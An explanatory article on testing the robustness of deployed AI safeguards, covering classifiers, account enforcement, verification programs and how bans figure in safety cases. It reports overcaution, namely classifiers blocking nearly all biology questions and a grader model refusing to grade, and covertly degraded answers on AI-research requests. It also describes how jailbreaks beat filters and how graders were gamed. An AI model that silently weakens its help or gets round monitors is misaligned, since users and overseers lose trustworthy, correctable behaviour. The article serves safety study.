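# Jailbreak research on deployed AI safeguards, and the protection its researchers need

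## What the research tests and why it puts accounts at risk

Jailbreak research on deployed safeguards is the branch of AI safety testing in which people attack a public AI product's safeguards to find out whether they work. A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards. AI companies rely on these safeguards to keep models with considerable knowledge of chemistry, biology and hacking from helping people who would misuse it, and outside researchers want to check whether the safeguards do so. They test the version the public uses because it has the safeguards in place.

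Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a determined user could get help with a chemical weapon from Claude, the chatbot made by the US company Anthropic. She opens an account and asks a question that the system should block, and it does. She learns very little from this, because a real attacker would rephrase and try again. So she does the same for days or weeks, and when an approach works, she tries it on other forbidden questions to see how widely it applies. Anthropic's logs now contain a long run of attempts to get weapons instructions, the last few successful, and no record of her reasons.

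Her activity looks almost exactly like the misuse that the company worries about most. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a hypothetical attacker with a basic scientific education who needs a jailbreak to get dozens of answers over weeks or months. Skilled testing takes similar persistence. Anthropic ran a public challenge in which people tried to get a model behind an earlier version of its filters to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who got past the filters on the first question, four answered all eight. Each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and the average was 50. The last answer alone took at least three hours. Anthropic later deployed different filters in its products, so these hours are only a rough guide, but this kind of work always takes more than a handful of messages. Anyone who did it on an ordinary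 account would also break Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which requires prior authorization for jailbreaking.

### The layers around a model

Access controls apply before the user types anything. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable is for general use and has safeguards that block or limit it in risky areas. Anthropic offers Mythos only to security specialists and life scientists it has vetted.

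Once a request reaches the model, the model may refuse it because its developers trained it to. Refusal alone is a weak barrier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against a model protected only by its safety training, compared with 4.4% when the company's first generation of safety classifiers was in place.

A safety classifier is a separate automated system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it judges harmful. Anthropic runs classifiers on both requests and answers in real time. Users don't always see the same thing when a classifier fires, which can mislead a tester. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that when a biology classifier fires on Claude Fable 5, the system passes the request to Opus 5, a less capable model, which replies instead. A tester who gets a helpful-looking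 answer therefore has to check which model wrote it before concluding that the classifier failed.

Classifiers also block harmless requests, which is called over-refusal, and some of this is deliberate. Anthropic says its cybersecurity classifiers block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably fine, to be surer of catching the dangerous ones. In biology, the margin was so wide at launch that Fable 5's classifiers blocked almost all questions. In August 2026 the company retrained them and cut the number of biology requests diverted to the weaker model by about 85%. Two people who tested Fable 5 a month apart that summer may therefore have tested quite different filters.

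Monitoring happens after the answer has gone out. Because nobody is waiting for a reply, Anthropic can use larger and slower classifiers than it can in real time, and it uses them to look for successful and attempted jailbreaks. A later review may therefore still identify a researcher who got past the real-time classifier.

The last layer is account enforcement, which includes warnings, limits, suspensions and bans for users whose activity looks like a violation. Anthropic reserves the right to take any of these steps if it suspects a breach of its policy, without first establishing one. It also states that running into a block is not in itself a sign of a violation. That is reassuring for a nurse whose question about a toxin triggers a classifier, but it helps a jailbreak researcher much less, because she keeps trying after being blocked.

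Refusals and classifiers are the filters that determine whether a request gets an answer, while enforcement determines whether the user keeps the account. People arguing publicly about jailbreaks often mistake which of these layers someone has beaten. In June 2026 a well-known jailbreaker known as Pliny posted what looked like a bypass of Fable 5, and Anthropic replied that it had found no evidence of anyone getting truly dangerous content past its strongest safeguards. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* explains that talking a model out of a conversational refusal is different from defeating an external classifier.

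### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

Jailbreaks also differ in reach. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests, while a narrow one unlocks a specific behavior. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic singles out "highly effective universal jailbreaks", which extract detailed, accurate and comprehensive information on most questions within a domain. To meet that definition, a method has to transfer from one question to the next and leave the model's abilities largely intact, since a jailbreak that impairs the model's reasoning is of little use to anyone building a weapon. Anthropic treats both properties as matters of degree.

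The eight-question challenge gives some idea of how the company measures the second property. Graders scored each successful answer against a list of details common in answers from a "helpful-only" model, a version that does not refuse. The jailbroken answers scored lower on average than the helpful-only model's on seven questions, in one case 6.0 against 9.6, and slightly higher on the other, 4.8 against 4.4. Anthropic reads the overall gap as evidence that jailbreaks degrade a model, though it concedes that much of the gap can be explained by participants moving on to the next question as soon as they had a passing score.

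How broadly a jailbreak works can matter a great deal. On June 12, 2026, the US government placed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The controls stayed in force until June 30, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). VPN Central reports that, by Anthropic's account, the only evidence the government had offered was verbal and concerned a potential narrow jailbreak.

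A researcher can demonstrate a narrow jailbreak with one forbidden answer. To show that a method is universal, she has to try it on many forbidden questions and collect the answers. A universal jailbreak is a more important finding, but testing for one makes her account history look worse.

### Filters and enforcement as separate switches

Some safety research, such as measuring how dangerous a model could be at its worst, needs the filters off, because a blocked request doesn't show whether the model could have answered. For example, Anthropic reports Claude Opus 5.5's scores "without safeguards" on tests of cybersecurity and protein design, including 81.3% on a test of rediscovering known software vulnerabilities. For Fable 5.2, it substitutes Mythos 5.2's score on tasks where Fable's safeguards would interfere.

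A robustness study measures how hard the filters are to beat, so turning them off for the researcher would ruin the result. The drop from 86% to 4.4% came from adding classifiers to a model. A researcher who attacked that model with its classifiers off would get a figure near 86%, which would not show how well the product that the public uses resists attack.

Enforcement is separate from filtering, and a provider can in principle turn off either one without the other. The four on/off combinations suit different studies.

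| | Enforcement on | Enforcement off |
|---|---|---|
| **Filters on** | End-to-end test: does the provider notice and stop an attacker before the attack succeeds? | Robustness study: how much effort does it take to find a jailbreak, and how far does it reach? |
| **Filters off** | Field study with vetted professionals: how much does the model help with sensitive but legitimate work? | Capability measurement: what is the most dangerous thing the model can do? |

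When all the safeguards are on, the tester is also measuring whether her account gets banned and how soon, so she can lose the account by running the test.

An enforcement exemption lets a researcher attack the safeguards without being banned, while the filters stay on and unchanged. Banning her would only spoil the data. If Anthropic had shut out the challenge participants after ten hours, nobody would have learned that four of them could get through in 33 hours or more. The most familiar arrangement of this type is the jailbreak bounty, which pays selected people for successful attacks. A provider can still monitor exempt accounts and record which ones it would have caught, without acting against them. Anthropic said in its 2025 report that it planned to run its monitoring classifiers on traffic from its own bounty program to see how many successful attackers they would identify.

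A provider that turns filters off for a user but keeps enforcement on trusts the user somewhat and still watches the account. Anthropic was already doing this in 2025 for some organizations, which it exempted from its real-time classifiers after vetting them by hand. It kept monitoring their accounts because the threats it listed included an attacker who wins approval under false pretenses or steals an approved customer's access key.

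The combination with both off belongs mostly to the companies themselves. Staff who run a helpful-only model in-house have no customer account to lose.

### What adjusted-safeguard programs provide

Anthropic gives some vetted people looser safeguards, which it calls "adjusted safeguards". The main examples are the Cyber Verification Program and the Life Sciences Verification Program. Each loosens filters in one field for people whose ordinary work the filters obstruct. A researcher who hears about this arrangement might reasonably take it for the permission she needs.

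Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out more detailed terms, with three tiers in force since October. Defense Access covers work such as analyzing malware and confirming reported vulnerabilities. It is the only tier open to individuals, who verify their identity with government photo ID, and Anthropic aims to decide on applications in two days. Red Team Access is for organizations that test their own or a client's security through authorized break-ins. Specialized Access covers testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

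The middle tier's name can mislead, because "red teaming" in AI safety usually means attacking the model. In this program, it means using the model to attack computer networks with their owners' consent. An approved red teamer may ask Claude to help write an exploit for a system she has permission to test, but her approval doesn't cover attacking Claude itself.

The program does not work for robustness studies, for two reasons. First, it loosens the cyber filters under study, so a jailbreak found there may not work against the filters that everyone else meets. Second, members still face enforcement. Anthropic states that its usage policy still applies in full, including the ban on unauthorized jailbreaking. It retains members' data by default to monitor for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

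The program adjusts only the cyber filters, so a member could avoid the first problem by attacking the biology filters, which work the same for her as for the public. But she would be doing so without authorization, from an account that Anthropic has matched to her passport or her employer.

The program is an imperfect fit even for measuring capability. Anthropic warns approved users that they may still encounter some refusals and blocks on work their tier allows. A researcher who scores the model under these conditions gets a lower bound on its capability, which is useful but weaker than the company's own figures without safeguards.

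The Life Sciences Verification Program works on the same principle. Anthropic describes it as access to its models with safeguards that are more permissive for biology-related work. The program exists because Fable 5 still diverted questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model even after the August update, which Anthropic admits made it unusable for professional biology research. Looser filters solve this over-refusal, but Anthropic handles attacks on the filters separately. Its help center, *Safeguards*, has a page for the Model Safety Bug Bounty Program apart from the Cyber Verification Program.

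OpenAI has built its biology programs in much the same way. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* lets select institutions with service agreements use a "less restricted version" of its services. OpenAI says its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. The application terms in OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* require a verifiable identity and affiliation, and a biology research purpose that fits the institution's mission. A virology institute can easily meet the last condition, but a computer scientist who wants to test whether the virology filter can withstand a month of attacks has no biology project to put on the form. Even if she had one, a less restricted service would not help her test the filter.

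The evidence for the comparison is weaker for the cyber programs. George Liu, in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, describes Anthropic's cyber program as similar to OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, in which he had already enrolled. He writes as a customer who went through the application steps, and his comparison does not show whether OpenAI's cyber terms give any protection to a member who tests the filters themselves.

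## Choosing which safeguards must be in place

A researcher planning a jailbreak study should decide what she wants to claim before she picks something to attack. "Claude Fable 5 resists jailbreaks" is too vague to test. She could instead test whether, in the first two weeks of July 2026, skilled attackers using Claude Fable 5 in the Claude app needed more than 40 hours to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons.

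That wording specifies the product, the model version, the dates and the kind of attacker. She can also work out from it which layers must be running: the app's standing instructions to the model, the model's trained refusals, and the classifiers on requests and answers. Account enforcement can be off, because the claim is about hours of effort, not bans. She then attacks these layers together, as an ordinary user would meet them, and notes anything in her setup that an ordinary user wouldn't have.

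### What a substitute can show

Testing a live product is slow and puts a researcher's accounts at risk, so she may prefer to test a substitute. She could use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. She could also rebuild a company's filter from its published description, or ask for a copy of the model with the filters off. Each of these substitutes supports some claims.

| Test subject | Claims the test can support | Claims it can't support |
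|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | A jailbreak method works on at least one model; a grading method is reliable | The method works on Claude or ChatGPT, or would take a certain time there |
| Rebuilt filter | The published design can stop a certain kind of attack | The company's own filter stops it equally often |
| Unfiltered copy of the product's model | The most harmful help the model could give; how much its trained refusals stop | How hard the product is to jailbreak |
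| Intact product | How hard this version was to jailbreak, on these dates, for attackers like these | How hard a later version will be |

A rebuilt filter is always an approximation. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trained its first generation of filters but omits some details for security. Newer filters are harder to copy because they include a probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activations. A probe trained on one model has to be retrained for another, so Anthropic trained a new one when it ran a public contest on Opus 4.8 with Fable 5's cyber classifier. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the contest's defenses were similar to Fable's but not identical.

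Results from an unfiltered copy can differ greatly from how the product behaves. ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in turning known flaws in a browser engine into working attacks. Mythos 5, running without safeguards, got all the way to running its own code in more than half of the 41 test environments. On the same benchmark, Fable 5's filters flagged 407 of 410 runs. The flag came after 27 turns on average, so a tester who stopped every run at ten turns might have recorded many of them as unblocked.

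### Why results for single layers don't combine

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 attacks. Without the classifier, the model gives harmful answers to 200 of them, or 20%. The classifier, tested alone, misses 50, or 5%. An attack succeeds against the full product only if the classifier misses it and the model gives a harmful answer.

If the two layers fail independently, the expected number of successes is 1,000 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 10. But if the 50 attacks that the classifier misses are all among the 200 that get past the model, 50 succeed, and if they are all among the 800 that the model refuses, none do. The single-layer results are the same in all these cases, so she can only conclude from them that between 0 and 50 attacks succeed.

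It's hard to guess whether a jailbreak that works on the model will also get past the classifier. A well-disguised request may get past both, but a long, strange prompt that overcomes the model's refusals may be easy for a classifier to detect.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared how different filters scored about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers had tried to get weapons information. None of these testers' work had been used to train the filters. Two classifiers of different sizes tended to rank the same exchanges as suspicious. A probe and a classifier agreed less often, and averaging their scores stopped more attacks than averaging the two classifiers' scores. A second filter built like the first therefore adds less protection than its own miss rate suggests.

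A researcher who ran the same 1,000 attacks on both layers and kept every result could count how many got past both. Published totals don't allow this, and the count would still miss faults in how the parts connect, so only a test of the intact system shows how many attacks actually succeed. In Anthropic's first red-teaming program, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced the success to a bug that let users receive up to 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, after the classifier had flagged an answer as harmful. A test of the classifier alone would have found nothing wrong, because it had correctly flagged the answer.

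### Anthropic's automated tests

The drop from 86% to 4.4% was measured in a test of this kind, with the model and its classifiers running together. Sharma and colleagues trained the request and answer classifiers on examples that a model generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content (the "constitution"). The answer classifier could stop an answer partway through.

The team generated attacks by automatically combining known jailbreak methods and text transformations, and aimed them at ten questions about chemical weapons. They threw out any prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from a helpful-only model. They also set aside 5,681 attacks built with methods they had not used to train the classifiers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary of the research, reports that the full set had 10,000 prompts.

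The classifiers had modest drawbacks. On 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from the Claude app, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable on questions about chemistry, where a filter for chemical weapons is most likely to make mistakes. Computing costs rose by 23.7%.

The first generation of classifiers judged requests and answers separately, so some attackers got through by making each look harmless without the other. To fix this in the second generation, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the request classifier with an "exchange classifier", which judges the answer in light of the request. It was more robust but cost 50% more to run than the old pair. To reduce the cost, they added a cheaper classifier that screened every exchange and passed only the suspicious ones to the exchange classifier.

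In the final version, the first stage is a probe, which adds almost no computation because it reuses calculations the model has already made. When the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier examines the exchange, and the system decides whether to block it by weighting the two scores almost equally. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

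| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic says the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% is an 87% drop from the 0.38% reported for the original system in the earlier paper. But in the table, Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the first-generation design refused 0.073% of traffic, so the new system improved on it by only about a third. The new system also refused slightly more traffic than the two intermediate designs. The reduction in computation is much larger, and Anthropic puts the final computing overhead at roughly 1% for a model the size of Opus 4.

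Any comparison of filters has to account for how often they refuse, since a filter that blocks everything can't be jailbroken. Cunningham and colleagues therefore tuned the main classifier in each of their early designs to flag 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. The prototype that human testers attacked in Anthropic's first program had no such limit and refused about 44% of traffic to the Claude app, so its resistance to jailbreaks is poor evidence about any filter a company could realistically deploy.

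### How well synthetic attacks stand in for people

The 86% figure is the share of jailbreak attempts that worked on an unfiltered Claude after the researchers had removed those that failed on a helpful-only model, not the share of all attempts. That screening is part of why the figure is so high. Sharma and colleagues also tried a random sample of prompts from their human testers without the screening, and the result was quite different.

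| Protection | Success rate of human testers' prompts |
|---|---|
| None (helpful-only model) | about 16% |
| Trained refusals | about 14% |
| Refusals and request classifier | 2% |
| Refusals and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Even with no safeguards, about 84% of these prompts failed, probably because testers had changed the meaning of their questions while trying to get around the filters, according to the paper. Reading the 0.5% as proof that the filters stopped 99.5% of attacks would therefore overstate their effect. A more informative result is that, in both tests, trained refusals stopped few of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, and the classifiers stopped most of the rest.

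The synthetic test also has weaknesses. Sharma and colleagues chose the classifiers' sensitivity settings using their jailbreak dataset, which may have made the results look slightly better than they would on fresh attacks. More importantly, the attacks were fixed in advance. A 4.4% success rate on 5,681 prompts would be about 250 successes, and a human who found one of those would build on it. The researchers found that no single method in their set answered all ten questions. They took this as a sign of protection against universal jailbreaks, but within a week of the public challenge opening, a participant had found a universal jailbreak for a system of the same design.

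Something similar happened with Fable 5. One of Anthropic's outside partners tried 30 public jailbreak methods on single-message requests for help with cyberattacks, and the model complied with none of the requests. But the UK government's AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for single-message cyber requests within a few hours.

An automated attacker that adapts to the responses it gets is a closer substitute for a person. Anthropic built one for Fable 5 from a helpful-only version of Opus 4.7. It had up to 400 turns to get the target model to complete a short cyber task, and it could rewind the conversation whenever a filter blocked it. It completed 57% of the tasks on Opus 4.8 with that model's default safeguards, and 5% on Fable 5. Anthropic points out that some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses, so the remaining 5% may not matter much.

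Fixed attacks are still useful for comparing two versions of a filter, because both face the same test. If many of the attacks succeed, the filter is clearly weak. But if nearly all fail, the researcher has learned little about what a patient human could do, and needs human testers to find out.

### Deciding whether an answer is harmful

All these success rates depend on what the graders counted as harmful. Sharma and colleagues had a model score each answer against details from a helpful-only model's answers, much as in the public challenge. In the automated test, an answer counted as a success if it covered at least a quarter of the topics in the helpful-only answers, including at least two harmful ones. It also had to pass a separate check for refusals, and the final grader had to confirm that it addressed the original question.

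The threshold can change the result considerably. In the first human program, nine reports answered more than six of the ten questions with at least half the detail of a helpful-only answer. When the researchers required the full detail, no report answered more than five.

Testers also learned to exploit the scoring. Some reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others drew out very long answers that collected points through volume. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the grading was easier to beat than the classifiers, and that many high-scoring answers would have been much less useful to an attacker than their scores implied. The graders also made errors in the other direction. During the public challenge, Anthropic used Claude as the grader, and it refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% on one question. Rerunning the grader would have changed only 0.26%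 of outcomes, but the refusals on that one question would have been a problem for a researcher reporting results by question.

A weak answer may also come from the model's lack of skill rather than from the safeguards. For its cyber tests, Anthropic chose tasks that earlier models could usually complete, so that a failure would point to a refusal or a block. The jailbreak itself can also make answers worse. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, but only 49% and 32.3% under two different jailbreaks. A jailbroken answer can therefore be long, confident and wrong, so the researcher needs a subject expert to read at least a sample of the answers.

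Companies often also ask whether the answer gives the user anything new. When Pliny announced a jailbreak of Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic said that the model had not written some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general information already available to the public, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

The report that led to the US export controls described how Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic said it then gave the same work to weaker models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 were among those that found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could write the exploit demonstration.

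This is a sensible way to judge how dangerous a jailbreak is, though Anthropic was assessing a criticism of its own product. But it doesn't show whether the safeguard worked. Anthropic accepts that the Amazon technique unlocked something the filter was supposed to block as part of its safety margin. A researcher should therefore record both whether the filter was meant to block each answer and whether the answer offers more than the user could get elsewhere. She can also pick questions whose answers aren't dangerous, as Sharma and colleagues did, so that a successful jailbreak doesn't give her weapons instructions.

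### Changes during the study

A model's name doesn't identify which filters are in use with it. Anthropic notes in the system card that it updates system prompts (the standing instructions) and classifier settings on a different schedule from its models. It describes its safety scores for Fable 5 as a snapshot from early June 2026.

The safeguards soon changed. When Fable 5 came back on July 1 after the export controls, it had a new classifier aimed at the Amazon technique. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Suppose a researcher had run 500 attacks in June, of which 20 succeeded, and another 500 in July, of which 2 succeeded. Her combined success rate of 2.2% wouldn't describe the product in either month.

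To catch such changes, she can record the date and time of every attempt and send the same small set of control prompts every day, some harmless and some that the filters have blocked before. If the responses change, she should report the results from before and after the change separately. She may cause the change herself, since a company that hears about a jailbreak during her study will probably fix it.

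A company can also agree not to change its filters during testing. Anthropic did this in its public challenge so that participants could search for weaknesses in one fixed set of classifiers. It notes that in normal operation it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered the filters and update the classifiers in response. A fixed system is better for measuring how strong a filter is, but a live system is more suitable if the claim being tested is about how the filter and the company's response work together.

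### Apps, APIs and fallback models

The same model can also behave differently depending on how the user reaches it. Anthropic tested Fable 5 on single harmful requests through the API, which developers use to build on the model, with no system prompt, and then with the Claude app's system prompt. The model avoided giving harmful help 96.94% of the time through the API and 98.51% of the time with the app's prompt, so it failed about twice as often through the API. It also refused fewer harmless requests through the API, 0.01% compared with 0.49%.

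The two routes also differ in what happens after a classifier fires. In the app, the request goes from Fable 5 to an Opus model, and the user is notified. The main API blocks the request by default and returns a reason, but developers can choose to have a fallback model answer. So the same attack may produce a refusal in one study and a helpful answer from Opus in another.

Fallback can distort results even when nobody is attempting a jailbreak. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding and command-line tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. In 20.9% of Fable's runs, a safeguard triggered and Opus 4.8 finished the task. The app displays a notice when this happens, but a script that saves only the text of the answer won't record the notice.

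Besides logging which model wrote each answer, the researcher has to decide beforehand how to count answers from Opus. Any answer from Opus counts as a successful block if she is claiming that Fable's own abilities are hard to unlock, but a harmful one counts as a failure if she is claiming that the product doesn't help attackers. The choice could change her results a lot, since Anthropic's automated attacker completed 57% of its tasks on Opus 4.8.

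### Fable 5's hidden limits on AI research

Logging works only if the product shows when a safeguard has acted. For up to three days in June 2026, Fable 5 had a safeguard that gave no indication when it acted.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9 with a 319-page system card. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) drew attention to a passage about limits on requests for "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing AI chips. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the card described these limits as "not visible to the user". Fable would keep answering such requests, but less effectively.

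The card no longer contains the original wording, but thezvi quotes the part about methods in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic could alter the user's prompt, adjust the model's internal activations with "steering vectors", or apply a small amount of extra training. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

Anthropic had thus disclosed the policy in its system card, where most people wouldn't look. Its launch post that day listed classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities, and promised to tell users whenever one of these triggered a fallback. The post didn't mention the limits on AI research. Even a user who had read the whole system card couldn't tell whether a particular answer had been weakened.

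AI researchers objected strongly, including some who usually side with Anthropic, and the company changed the safeguard on June 10. It told Fortune (2026) that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 starting that week, and that the API would return a reason for each refusal. The system card's change log for June 11 confirms that Anthropic replaced the first version of the safeguard, and the current text lists frontier AI development among the topics that trigger a fallback. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change, but the restriction remained and he wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely.

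Willison also quotes Anthropic's explanation for hiding the limits. Users can probe a visible safeguard, so making it robust takes time. A hidden one can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms, which let the company release the model sooner. Anthropic apologized and called this the wrong tradeoff. Hiding the safeguard is a problem for outside testing because nobody would know when they were testing it, which is also why it could be weaker.

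A researcher who gets a poor answer from a secretly weakened model may conclude that the model lacks the skill, or that her jailbreak has damaged its reasoning. This confusion is realistic because, according to Anthropic, early prototypes of the hidden limits caused repeated reasoning failures, though the company fixed the resulting signs of distress in the model before launch. She is also unlikely to trigger such a safeguard by chance. If it affects 0.03% of requests, someone who sends 1,000 ordinary requests has about a 26% chance of triggering it at least once, and she wouldn't notice if she did.

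The most direct check is to run the same tasks with the safeguard off and compare the answers, which normally requires the company's help. Before testing begins, the researcher can at least ask the company to list every safeguard active on her account, including any that users can't see, and to notify her of changes. If the company declines, she can still report how the product behaved, but she can't be sure which safeguard, if any, was responsible.

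## Measuring account bans when the tester is protected from them

Someone who keeps asking for weapons instructions may lose his account. Replacing it takes time, so bans are themselves a safeguard, even if he comes back. A researcher with an enforcement exemption doesn't face bans, so she attacks a weaker system than a real attacker does. Without the exemption she would face the full system, but a ban on the second day could end a study planned for six weeks.

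Companies rely on bans when they argue that a product is safe to release. In its 2025 system card for *ChatGPT agent*, which browses the web and carries out tasks, OpenAI accepts that someone may discover a universal jailbreak after release. It considers the risk small enough partly because users who seek dangerous biological information may lose their accounts. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a similar strategy for Fable 5. The company tried to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive, and to monitor closely enough to shut down successful ones quickly. It keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days partly for this purpose. A study that ignores enforcement can't check this part of either company's argument.

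### The safety case's two evaluations

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed proposal for measuring bans separately. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. This one concerns a hypothetical company whose AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The novice has little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and spends more than two weeks on the attempt. The paper's numbers are illustrative, not measurements of a real product.

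The hypothetical company uses trained refusals, classifiers on requests and answers, and identity checks on new accounts. It temporarily suspends users who repeatedly make suspicious requests, then warns and finally bans those who continue. In the worst cases, a human reviewer reports the user to the authorities.

Clymer and colleagues propose a "main evaluation" that tests everything except the bans. Testers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, with grading much like that in Anthropic's public challenge. The company tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their recorded time, but it doesn't carry out the bans. Testers earn more for better results, so they still have a reason to avoid bans. The paper argues against carrying out the bans because testers who keep losing accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks, and their results vary more.

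The size of the penalty comes from a "ban evaluation", in which a separate team measures how long the identity checks would delay a banned user. The company has to do this only once for each set of checks. Because the team can't try anything illegal, experts adjust its figure for what a criminal might do. The adjusted figure is probably the least reliable number in the method, since willingness to break the law is one of the main differences between a criminal and a hired tester.

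Adding the two results is safer than multiplying the miss rates of a model and a classifier tested separately. The would-be bans come from the same queries that produced the jailbreak, so the company knows how many bans accompanied each successful jailbreak, and only the time per ban comes from a different test.

The separation can still hide some problems. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from an industry body of AI companies, notes that testing controls one at a time helps locate a weakness, while testing them together can reveal faults in how they interact, even when each works properly alone. Bans may also interact with each other. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, the company may respond to a violation by also closing the user's other accounts and trying to detect new ones. A fixed time per ban would be too low if each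 ban makes the next one come sooner.

### What bans add to an attacker's time

Suppose that developing an attack takes 400 queries, that the classifier flags a tenth of them, and that the company bans an account after five flags. An ordinary attacker collects 40 flags and loses about eight accounts. A protected tester sends the same 400 queries and loses none. If each of them sends 80 queries a day, her log shows five days of work. The attacker needs those five days plus the time to replace eight accounts:

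total days = 400/80 + (400 × flag rate/5) × days per replacement

The table shows his total for three flag rates and three levels of identity check. All the numbers are invented.

| Queries flagged | Accounts lost | Total if each replacement takes half a day | Total at 3 days each | Total at 14 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 7 days | 17 days | 61 days |
| 10% | 8 | 9 days | 29 days | 117 days |
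| 20% | 16 | 13 days | 53 days | 229 days |

The protected tester logs five days in every case. At a 10% flag rate, the attacker's total is a little under twice as long if identity checks are weak and more than 20 times as long if they are strict.

If identity checks were so strict that nobody could return after a ban, the attacker would have to finish his 400 queries before his fifth flag. At a 10% flag rate, he can expect to reach the fifth flag after about 50 queries. At a 1% flag rate, he can expect only four flags in 400 queries and has about a 63% chance of finishing without a ban. Strict identity checks therefore achieve little when the classifier rarely flags the attack.

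The speed of enforcement matters just as much. In the table, a ban follows the fifth flag immediately. If a human reviewer takes two days to confirm it, the attacker sends another 160 queries and loses the account at about query 210 instead of query 50. He uses about two accounts instead of eight. With three days per replacement, his total time falls from 29 days to 11.

The calculation also assumes that the attacker behaves like the tester, but an attacker has more reason to be cautious. Suppose he works more carefully, so he needs 600 queries, but the classifier flags only 3% of them. He collects 18 flags and loses three accounts, and the attack takes 16.5 days, including three days to replace each account. A provider that estimated this time from the flags of a tester who doesn't face bans would get 29 days and overstate the protection that bans provide. Clymer and colleagues' time penalty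 is meant to prevent this, but it works only if testers' pay depends on it.

It's also debatable whether a day of waiting should count as much as a day of work. In the 29-day case, the attacker spends 24 days waiting for accounts, and he may be able to work on other parts of his project during that time. A researcher should report waiting time and working time separately.

### From time to risk

Clymer and colleagues combine the testers' results into a curve that relates time spent getting past the safeguards, including penalties for bans, to the number of requests answered. They then use an "uplift model" to estimate how much harm the safeguarded assistant would add. Expected harm per year is

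R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the expected damage from a successful one. The function p(t) gives the chance that an attempt succeeds after t days, and f(t) describes how long misusers are willing to keep trying. The company calculates R for a world with the safeguarded assistant and for one with no assistant, and the difference is the added risk. (The paper's printed formula for a world with no assistant uses the success curve for an unsafeguarded one, apparently by mistake.)

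The safeguards enter the calculation through a second equation:

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unsafeguarded(r/Q)

A novice with an unsafeguarded assistant makes Q requests a day, so r requests take him r/Q days. E(r) is the extra time he needs to get past the safeguards for those r requests. The equation means that he reaches the same chance of success as he would without safeguards, but E(r) days later.

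Suppose he needs 90 answers and can get three a day, the maximum in the paper's example. Without safeguards, he finishes in 30 days. If E(90) is five days, as measured by the protected tester, he finishes on day 35. If bans are included, with a 10% flag rate and three days to replace each account, E(90) is 29 days and he finishes on day 59. If he would stop after 45 days, he gets all his answers under the protected tester's figure but not when bans are included, so leaving out bans would make the company overestimate the risk from him.

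The model rests on six assumptions. Clymer and colleagues admit that some are false, but think the company can make all of them conservative, meaning that any error should overstate the risk:

- An attempt succeeds only if it lasts at least two weeks.
- A fixed number of attempts occur each year, spread evenly over time.
- Attempts are independent of each other.
- The assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
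- Safeguards don't change which requests a novice makes, or their order.
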